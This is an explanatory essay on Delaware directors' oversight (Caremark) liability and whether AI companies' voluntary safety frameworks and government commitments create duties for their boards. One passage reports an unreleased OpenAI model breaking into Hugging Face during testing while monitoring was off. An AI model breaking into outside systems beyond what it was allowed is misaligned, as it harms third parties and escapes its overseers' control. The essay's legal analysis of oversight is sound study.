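# Voluntary AI safety commitments and directors' liability for failed oversight

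## What is an oversight claim against directors?

An oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim after a 1996 case, is a shareholder's suit to hold a company's directors personally liable for losses because they failed to watch over the business. Directors are rarely found liable on this ground. AI companies have made many public promises about safety, some of them voluntary commitments given at a government's invitation or on the company's own initiative. Many have also published a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its AI models. On their face, no one can enforce these promises. But directors might face an oversight claim if their company departs from its own safety framework and they knew, or took care not to know. Whether the claim could succeed depends chiefly on the law of Delaware, where most large American public companies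 are incorporated.

### What directors owe, and who can sue

Directors run a company on behalf of others, so the law treats them as fiduciaries, who must use their power for the company and its shareholders and not for themselves. In Delaware, directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to be informed and to deliberate. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing. It also forbids acting in bad faith, meaning knowingly disregarding the job, even when a director has nothing to gain.

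Neither duty makes directors liable for being wrong. Under the business judgment rule, a judge reviews how the board reached a decision but not its merits. The classic statement of the rule is in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court for corporate disputes, wrote that even a decision a judge finds "stupid" or "egregious" is no ground for liability if the process was rational or the board was trying in good faith to serve the company. He added that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors.

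Directors rarely lose money over a careless process, because Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's charter excuse them from damages for breaching the duty of care. These exculpation clauses are standard at public companies. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a law firm's briefing for boards, explains that a charter cannot excuse disloyalty, which includes a sustained or conscious failure of oversight that amounts to bad faith. At a company with such a clause, a shareholder who wants damages from directors therefore has to prove something worse than negligence.

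An oversight claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. Boards seldom sue their own members, so the law allows a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any recovery goes to the company. A customer injured by the company's product may have other claims but does not have an oversight claim.

Deciding whether the company should sue is normally the board's business. Before a shareholder can take over the company's lawsuit, they must therefore either ask the board to sue or show demand futility, which means presenting specific facts that give reason to doubt the board could decide impartially. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a Delaware Supreme Court case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the directors held fifteen votes between them, and the shareholder had to cast doubt on the holders of eight. The lower court had counted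 only seven. The Supreme Court added the eighth because it found it reasonable to doubt that a retired finance chief could impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive. The chief executive's father had hired the finance chief as an administrative assistant in 1981, and the family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him.

Friendship is one ground for doubt, but in an oversight claim the usual ground is the directors' own risk of liability. Ervine (2026), in *Duty of Oversight*, describes the test as whether more than half the board faces a substantial likelihood of liability. To be allowed to sue, the shareholder must therefore plead facts suggesting bad faith by most of the board, which makes the preliminary question nearly the same as the main one.

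### The two routes

Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Federal law barred it from paying doctors to refer Medicare and Medicaid patients. Prosecutors said it had disguised such payments as research grants and consulting agreements. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid roughly $250 million in total. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise.

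They had to overcome a 1963 precedent, in which the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" against their own staff. Allen read that narrowly. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without information, and that no sensible director could ignore the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991, which had sharply raised the penalties for corporate crime while rewarding companies that had compliance programs. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to assure themselves that an adequate reporting system exists. If they fail to, they may in theory be liable for losses caused by "non-compliance with applicable legal standards". But liability would require "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight". He called the theory possibly the hardest in corporate law to win a judgment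 on.

Caremark ended in a settlement under which the directors paid nothing and the company set up a new compliance committee. Allen, who approved the settlement, thought the claims against the directors were "extremely weak".

Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his test in Stone v. Ritter. The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees had not filed the suspicious-transaction reports that anti-money-laundering law requires. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) sets out the court's two routes to liability. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had a system and "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations". Most cases of the second kind depend on red flags, which are warnings that reached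 the board and pointed to wrongdoing or serious harm the board had a duty to address. On either route, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

The court in Stone also moved the claim from the duty of care, where Allen had discussed it, to the duty of loyalty, and treated good faith as a condition of loyalty. As a result, a charter clause no longer protects directors who fail this test, but the shareholder must prove that they acted in bad faith. AmSouth's directors won even though a federal agency had concluded that the bank's program lacked adequate oversight by the board and management.

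Courts often group these two kinds of suit with a third, the Massey claim, which shareholders can bring against directors who knowingly cause or allow the company to break the law, even if they do so to increase its profits.

### Blue Bell and the "mission critical" risk

For more than a decade after Stone, judges routinely dismissed oversight claims. The Blue Bell case changed that, and its facts explain why. The company made almost nothing but ice cream. According to the complaint, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the states repeatedly found problems at its plants from 2009 on, including condensation dripping into cartons waiting to be filled. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a potentially deadly bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014.

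According to the complaint, none of this reached the board. The directors met on 29 January 2014, days after a laboratory had twice reported positive samples from the Oklahoma plant, and the minutes contain nothing about the results. In April they discussed plant operations "briefly". In September they heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They met again on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials had notified the company of positive tests, and did not discuss listeria. Four days later the company began a limited recall, and by 20 April it had recalled everything it made. Eight people had fallen ill and three of them died. Blue Bell shut its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and had to accept a rescue investment that diluted its shareholders. The shareholder could sue over this financial damage, but not over the deaths.

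The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside testing and regular operational reports from management, so the court reasoned that the shareholder was complaining about existing controls that had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed because the manuals and audits showed only what management was doing, not that the directors had made any arrangement to hear about food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule required managers to pass safety reports up to it. Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company with one product, and held that a board which makes no effort to stay informed about such a risk has not made the good-faith effort the law requires.

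The label "mission critical" affects what a judge can infer about directors, but it does not create a stricter duty. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2024) observes that courts use how central a risk is to the company to distinguish legitimate delegation from deliberately ignoring the risk. A director of a large conglomerate may honestly leave the safety of a minor product to others, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason why an ice-cream company's board would never ask whether the ice cream was safe.

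The requirement is still modest. Strine wrote that a board must "try", and he declined to examine how well any system worked. He listed earlier suits that had failed because the shareholders had to concede that a committee, a reporting protocol or outside monitors existed. One of those suits, against the directors of General Motors, followed the deaths of customers. A board with a functioning safety committee and decent minutes is probably safe from a claim by the first route.

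### Why bad faith is hard to plead, and harder to prove

For the remaining kind of claim, based on red flags, the shareholder must say in detail what the directors were thinking, and must do so before discovery, when the other side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Directors who decide to ignore the law do not usually record the decision, so judges rely on outward signs. Shapira identifies several: how central the risk was, how closely past warnings matched the eventual harm, and how clear the legal obligation was that the company violated.

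Boeing's case shows how demanding this standard is. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, its board overhauled its oversight and created an aerospace safety committee, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) recounts. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued. They treated nearly every update the board had received about manufacturing risk as a red flag it had ignored. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. By Ervine's account, the judge objected that the plaintiffs were turning thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty, and held that a red flag must be "sufficiently similar" to the disaster that follows it, so a general warning about risk is not enough. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) concludes that a shareholder needs "fairly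 extreme facts".

Plaintiffs do sometimes find such facts. Earlier in 2026 the same court refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, a real-estate brokerage, had failed to respond in good faith to clear warnings of sexual misconduct, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures* (2026).

A shareholder who defeats a motion to dismiss has not yet proved the claim. At that stage nobody has testified, and the judge takes the well-pleaded facts as true and draws fair inferences in the shareholder's favour. The Blue Bell shareholder won the right to discovery in 2019. The trial opened in February 2026, eleven years after the outbreak, and the testimony was mixed. The former chief executive testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept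 detailed minutes (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). Two days later, the head of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011 and that the same chief executive had stopped further testing and shipped the products (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026).

When the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) judged a win for the directors highly probable, though the court had reacted skeptically to some of their testimony about the reporting system. The article also called this the first Caremark trial. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, identifies an earlier one against Meta's directors, which opened in July 2025 and was perhaps the first to involve a director of a public company. Either way, nearly thirty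 years passed between Allen's opinion and the first trial, so there is very little law on what proves a failure of oversight.

### Where AI stands

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk as of 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), and none appears to have done so by September 2026.

Commentators mostly expect courts to apply the existing test. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI changes the evidence by which directors show good faith but not the standard of bad faith. He writes mainly about companies that use AI to monitor themselves, but he also expects AI to count as mission critical where a company's core operations depend on it. A company whose business is developing AI models fits that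 description at least as well, and a Delaware judge would be unlikely to consider the models' safety peripheral to that business.

However, it may not be enough for a risk to be central to the company's business. In a 2022 case over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, the Delaware Court of Chancery readily called cybersecurity mission critical for online service providers. The shareholders still lost, partly because they had not credibly alleged that the directors let the company itself break the law. The other cases all involved legal requirements. Blue Bell was subject to FDA regulations, which require food makers to have a written safety plan, and AmSouth was subject to the Bank Secrecy Act.

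Caremark is the most instructive case here because it involved both a company rule and a statute. From 1989 the company's internal guide to contracts, which lawyers revised almost every year, prohibited payments for referrals. But the indictments, the fines and the shareholders' suit all arose from a federal statute that prohibited the same thing, so Allen did not need to consider what would follow if only the guide had prohibited them. An AI company's safety framework often has no such statute behind it. The company wrote it, can usually rewrite it, and may break no law by departing from it unless a statute or a settlement has made it binding. A shareholder would therefore have difficulty showing that directors who knowingly allowed such a departure acted in what a Delaware court would recognise as bad faith.

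## What have AI companies promised, and what does each promise require of the board?

A shareholder who accuses directors of ignoring a breach of a safety framework must first show that the breach occurred, which depends on what the company wrote. The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework". Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 2026. OpenAI announced its current version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it appears not to have replaced it yet.

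Each document mixes statements about what the company does now, procedures it will follow, commitments to act if some condition arises, and goals. A company can break any of the first three, some more easily than others, but it can miss a goal without breaking a promise.

### Statements of fact and procedures

A present-tense statement is true or false on the day the company makes it. Google DeepMind states that before it first releases each new frontier model outside the company, it assesses the model for critical capabilities, meaning abilities that could lead to severe harm if nothing were done to contain them. A footnote allows it to skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. OpenAI states that "we do not deploy models" that reach its High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Releasing even one such model without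 any safeguards would make that statement false, but releasing one with weak safeguards might not, since OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

Anthropic makes many of its factual statements in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to describe the dangers its models pose and the protections in place. It promises that its later practice will match each description, or that it will track and report noteworthy departures. So Anthropic can probably drop an important safeguard without breaking this promise, but only if it discloses the change in the next report.

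Procedural commitments specify dates and numbers, so a breach is easy to prove. Anthropic must give the full text of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

But a breach of procedure may do no harm. Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024 and admitted to several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that each lapse posed minimal risk and extended the deadline to six months. A board that knew about the three-day delay and did nothing would face little risk from an oversight claim, because the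 delay caused the company no loss that a shareholder could sue to recover.

### Conditional commitments

The promises with the largest consequences apply only under certain conditions. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches its Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra can find new security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

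The company has to notice that a condition has arisen before it can act on it. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model, and that the company's chief scientist explained that they had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing. It also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. An honest underestimate like this is at worst bad judgment, for which directors are not liable. Their position would be different if someone had told them that the company was training a dangerous model unmonitored.

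Companies and their critics may also disagree about what a condition means, as OpenAI and a watchdog group did over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic's conditional commitments depend on its competitors' positions. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match their standard and to delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily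 to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies. A shareholder would have even less information, and would have to show that the directors knew the situation applied.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model is "highly capable". A model qualifies if the company concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes as a very high bar. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

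On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true. But Anthropic's policy attaches its extra duties to highly capable *models*, so it is unclear whether a determination about the company's rate of progress triggers them.

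METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. A judge would be unlikely to find bad faith in a board that accepted management's view on a question this close.

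Google DeepMind's conditions are looser still. The company may release a model that reaches a critical level for misuse if it assesses that its protections have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It may consider what other companies have released. If their models are as capable and have few protections, Google DeepMind reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. For the model's security, it can either meet a recommended level or "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate. These conditions are hard to breach because the company can satisfy them by its own assessment. The clearest breach would be to release the model without making the assessment.

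### Goals

Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap lists targets that the company says are "not hard commitments". In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined, and the company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October 2026.

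Missing the date would not have breached Anthropic's framework, but failing to report the miss would have, because Anthropic promises to report whether it meets its goals. It also says that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. That promise would be very hard to enforce because it concerns the company's motives.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are weaker than its own goals, and it says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. OpenAI has used similar language about training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence, like those used in aviation. But OpenAI called this "an aspirational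 north star" and said it was still working on a framework for these practices.

### What Anthropic's directors hear and decide

Anthropic uses its firmest language for governance. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made a central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A rewrite in February 2026 removed that promise, but the governance section still begins "We commit", and much of the section concerns getting information to the people in charge.

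The process usually starts with an employee who suspects the company is violating its policy. The employee can report this, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a director. The company must investigate promptly, take corrective action if the report is well founded, and document the report and its findings. It also promises to protect the employee from retaliation. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

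Every quarter, the board receives an update on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". If the company determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It may also tell the public, but does not have to.

Directors also receive Anthropic's Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether the company's plans for development and deployment can go ahead. They must then promptly send the report and their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors. They must include the feedback they collected from staff, who are supposed to look for gaps and weak methods. A director who reads all of this would see what the company's own experts thought was wrong with the report.

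The board only has to listen on most of this, but it must make some decisions itself, including whether to approve each change to the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so a director who has served through this year could hardly claim not to know the text.

The board and the Trust must also explicitly approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, namely that the company's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway. This requirement probably leaves directors more exposed than any other in the policy, because they would be approving, by name and in writing, a decision to proceed despite high risk across the industry.

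If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full text and comment publicly. The board, the Trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can each decide that a report meets these conditions. If the directors received a heavily redacted report on such a model and said nothing, they would have failed to use a power the policy gives them.

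These arrangements make it much harder for a shareholder to claim that the board "utterly failed" to set up a reporting system. Unlike Blue Bell, Anthropic requires managers to pass safety reports up to the board, and if the company follows that rule, the claim is not plausible. But if the reports stopped coming and no director asked why, the policy would become evidence against the board, since the board approved it and must have known that a report was due.

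The same arrangements leave a record of what directors knew and when. The Blue Bell shareholder had to rely on what was missing from the minutes, whereas a shareholder at Anthropic could look for a dated notice that a breach had occurred and was dangerous. Management would already have investigated the breach, so the directors could not easily dismiss the notice as a rumour or a general warning. If the minutes of the next few meetings contained nothing about the breach, and the same safeguard later failed and caused the company heavy losses, the shareholder would have most of the facts that the Boeing plaintiffs lacked. The shareholder would still have to persuade a court that the directors had a legal duty to act on a breach of the company's own policy.

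The quarterly updates are less useful to a shareholder. Most of the complaints they list will probably be minor or unfounded, and a board that reads them every three months, with management's explanation of each, looks diligent. The judge in the Boeing case refused to treat thorough reporting as a sign of disloyalty.

The system also has gaps. Managers decide whether a report is substantiated and whether the risk is material, so if they wrongly reject a serious complaint, the board will see it only as one entry in a quarterly update. The policy does not define "promptly" or require the directors to do anything once notified.

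### Who decides at OpenAI and Google

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. A rejected recommendation would be the most useful document for a shareholder. If the committee saw it and the danger it described then occurred, the committee's members would have had a specific warning from the company's own experts.

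That would implicate the committee but might not implicate enough of the board to show demand futility, since the other directors could say they relied on the committee.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own sections on who is responsible for managing risk and how the company approves changes. OpenAI (2026) says this document shows how its practices fit legal requirements such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses its statutory duties in separate documents. This separation makes it easier for a company to argue that the promises in its voluntary document were never legal obligations.

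Google gives its directors the least defined role. According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026*, a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. Google also has an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, made up of members of Google's senior management and of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. Some Alphabet directors therefore have a regular place to hear about the most serious risks, but the rest of the board does not automatically learn what they hear. One commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and says the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

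Alphabet is also a much larger and more varied business than Anthropic or OpenAI, so its directors can more credibly say that they left the safety of particular models to the people who run Google DeepMind. That argument weakens as AI becomes more central to what Google sells.

### Promises made to governments

Companies have also made promises at the invitation of governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments, and nine more joined over the following year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do.

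*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published by the White House, describes the commitments as voluntary and says that the companies intend them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the best available at the time. The companies did not say whose regulations would count, so one of them could argue that a state law had already ended some of its promises. The commitments give boards no particular role.

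At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the next set, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. These are also "voluntary commitments", but they are more demanding. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Read literally, that is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which promises a delay only in certain situations involving competitors. However, the signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", as long as they explained the changes publicly.

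The Seoul text comes closer to requiring something of the board, because the signatories promised to develop internal governance and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep their commitments. But they did not promise to involve directors, so a company could probably comply by appointing a competent executive.

The most recent commitments are in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Because of the words "where appropriate", a shareholder could hardly show that a company had broken the testing promise unless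 it had refused all testing. The promise to share alerts is more definite. A company that concealed a serious incident from the other signatories would have trouble reconciling that with its promise.

### How far companies specify and keep their promises

Two studies have used public documents to try to measure how well companies have kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring rubric for the eight commitments of 2023 and applied it to all sixteen companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

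The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so the zeros do not mean that those eleven companies left their models unprotected. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The commitments were also often vague, so the researchers had to decide what each one required in practice, and a company could reasonably say that it never agreed to their version. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check these promises than that companies broke them, and it cannot show what any board knew.

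In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can be catastrophic. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified how much risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

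This study rates what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework or score badly while being careful. The standard is also demanding for a young technology, since nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from an AI model as engineers can for some machinery. The ratings are partly out of date because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published new versions of their frameworks.

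Still, the low scores matter for directors, because a company that never says when it would pause cannot breach its framework by continuing. A shareholder would most want to point to the thresholds that are missing.

Neither study could establish whether a company follows its framework internally, because that requires access to the company's records. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they might confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and reached the board without checking whether its conclusions were right. METR's review in November examined the conclusions instead.

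Anthropic's policy does not require the company to publish the annual review or give it to the directors. If they did receive it, a finding that the company had broken its own procedures would be harder to dismiss than an employee's complaint, because it would come from an outsider the company had hired to check.

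## Is breaking the company's own safety policy a breach of law?

Breaking the policy is probably not a breach of law if no statute, court order or settlement requires the company to follow it. Delaware judges mostly ask whether directors knowingly let the company violate positive law, meaning binding law such as statutes, regulations and judge-made rules. A company's own safety policy is none of these. Directors who knowingly allow a breach of the policy may be making a bad decision, but the breach alone does not show bad faith. The same conduct could still break a law, and the policy might then help a shareholder prove the violation.

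### Standards that do not bind

The closest rulings concern two cyberattacks. In one, hackers exposed the data of up to 500 million guests through a reservation system that Marriott had acquired when it bought Starwood, a rival hotel company. Marriott's directors had learned in February 2017 that Starwood's rules did not require compliance with the payment-card industry's security standard. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*, Will (2021) dismissed the shareholder's suit, reasoning that departing from "non-binding industry standards" is not the same as knowingly breaking the law. Shareholders of SolarWinds, the other company attacked, relied on Securities and Exchange Commission guidance about disclosing cyber risks and on a New York Stock Exchange cybersecurity guide. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Judge Sam Glasscock of the Delaware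 Court of Chancery found that neither was positive law on how a company must manage cybersecurity. SC Media (2023) reported that the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in May 2023 for the reasons he had given. Under this reasoning, a company that breaks its own safety policy does not seem to break the law, because such a policy is even further from being law than a regulator's guidance.

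The card standard in Marriott had some force because financial institutions required it of the companies they contracted with. But Delaware law tolerates even a deliberate breach of contract. Ervine (2023), in *Many Lessons to Come from Suit Against Fox Board*, cites law professor Ann Lipton's point that directors may choose an "efficient breach", breaking a contract because that is more profitable than keeping it. Another Delaware case concerned excessive personal use of company aircraft by executives of the shoe company Skechers. According to Jim Hamilton Blog (2024), the court held that even if the flights violated the executives' employment agreements, they were not so extensive or so legally doubtful that good faith required the board to adopt a policy on them. A shareholder would have to explain why directors owe more respect to a voluntary framework than to an enforceable contract.

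However, neither cyberattack case involved a policy that the company had written for itself and told the public it followed. A judge could distinguish them on that basis, and might look to a case about a cancer drug.

### The Clovis protocol

Clovis Oncology was testing a lung-cancer drug, Roci. The main measure of success was the share of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. Clovis had chosen a widely used protocol, RECIST, which counts a tumour as having shrunk only if a scan confirms it. According to Open Casebook's *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2024), Clovis reported unconfirmed results, knowing that the FDA would not accept them, because it wanted to reach the market before a competing drug. Clovis eventually withdrew Roci from FDA review. In October 2019 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim that the directors had ignored red flags about the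 data.

The Clovis case looks like a good precedent for a shareholder in an AI company. Clovis's managers allegedly did not follow the company's own trial protocol because they wanted to beat a rival, much as an AI company might release a model before finishing the tests its framework requires.

But the protocol was backed by federal regulation. Clovis had submitted it to the FDA, as Goodwin's *Caremark Round II* (2019) notes, and federal drug rules make a trial's sponsor responsible for ensuring that the trial follows the protocol on file. The FDA would also decide whether Clovis could sell the drug, and it wanted confirmed results. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Highlights the Significance of Director Oversight* describes the allegations as a failure to monitor both the trial protocols and "compliance with regulatory mandates". The directors then allegedly let the company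 mislead investors about how well the drug worked and how likely the FDA was to approve it. The shareholders could therefore allege violations of a regulator's requirements and false statements to the market, as well as a broken protocol.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Court Again Finds Bad Faith Adequately Pled Against Directors* (2019) calls the rules that Clovis flouted "governing industry protocols", a description that alone would make them resemble Marriott's card standard. The FDA's role explains why the cases came out differently, and the judge in Clovis distinguished overseeing business risk from overseeing compliance with positive law, including regulatory mandates. An AI company would be in Clovis's position if it had to file its framework with an agency and get the agency's approval before releasing a model. Some newer statutes go part of the way by requiring a company to follow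 the framework it publishes. Clovis is of little help to a shareholder if no law backs the company's framework in either of these ways.

### Danger without illegality

A shareholder could also argue that directors must respond to grave dangers even if no law addresses them. In the Blue Bell case, Strine called food safety "mission critical" and said the board had a duty to learn of "risks or problems requiring their attention", which need not be legal problems. But Strine also described what the board must monitor as the company's "central compliance risk", in a passage that Will quotes, and Glasscock later read the case as being about compliance with food-safety regulation.

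Judges have been reluctant to extend oversight liability from violations of law to business risk. Skadden's *Caremark Developments* (2024) sorts recent oversight claims into those about business risk and those about violations of positive law. It quotes the Court of Chancery's warning that the doctrine "is not a tool to hold fiduciaries liable for everyday business problems". The judges' main concern is hindsight. After a disaster, almost any risk that a board accepted looks reckless, and a court cannot easily tell whether the directors weighed it badly or were unlucky.

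Still, the question remains open. In SolarWinds, the Delaware Court of Chancery said that no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, but Vice Chancellor Glasscock thought he could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable. He also repeated the Delaware Supreme Court's definition in Disney, under which directors act in bad faith if they intend to break positive law or intentionally fail to act "in the face of a known duty to act". The second kind of bad faith does not require breaking the law, but a shareholder would still have to show where the duty came from and that the directors knew of it.

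The dismissal of the Boeing suit in August 2026 gives the argument some further support. According to the account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the court said a shareholder must allege either that directors knowingly caused a violation of positive law or that they "consciously disregarded clear warnings" of serious corporate trauma. If the second alternative is separate from the first, it could cover a danger not mentioned in any statute.

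Suppose an AI company's safety staff warn the board that a safeguard has failed, that attackers already know how to exploit the failure, and that the likely result is an accident large enough to ruin the company. The directors do not discuss the warning, and the accident happens. A Delaware judge might well let a claim against the directors proceed. But the claim would rest on the warning, and it would hardly matter whether the company's safety policy had also required the safeguard. If the directors had discussed the warning and decided the risk was worth taking, the claim would probably fail, because weighing risks is a board's job.

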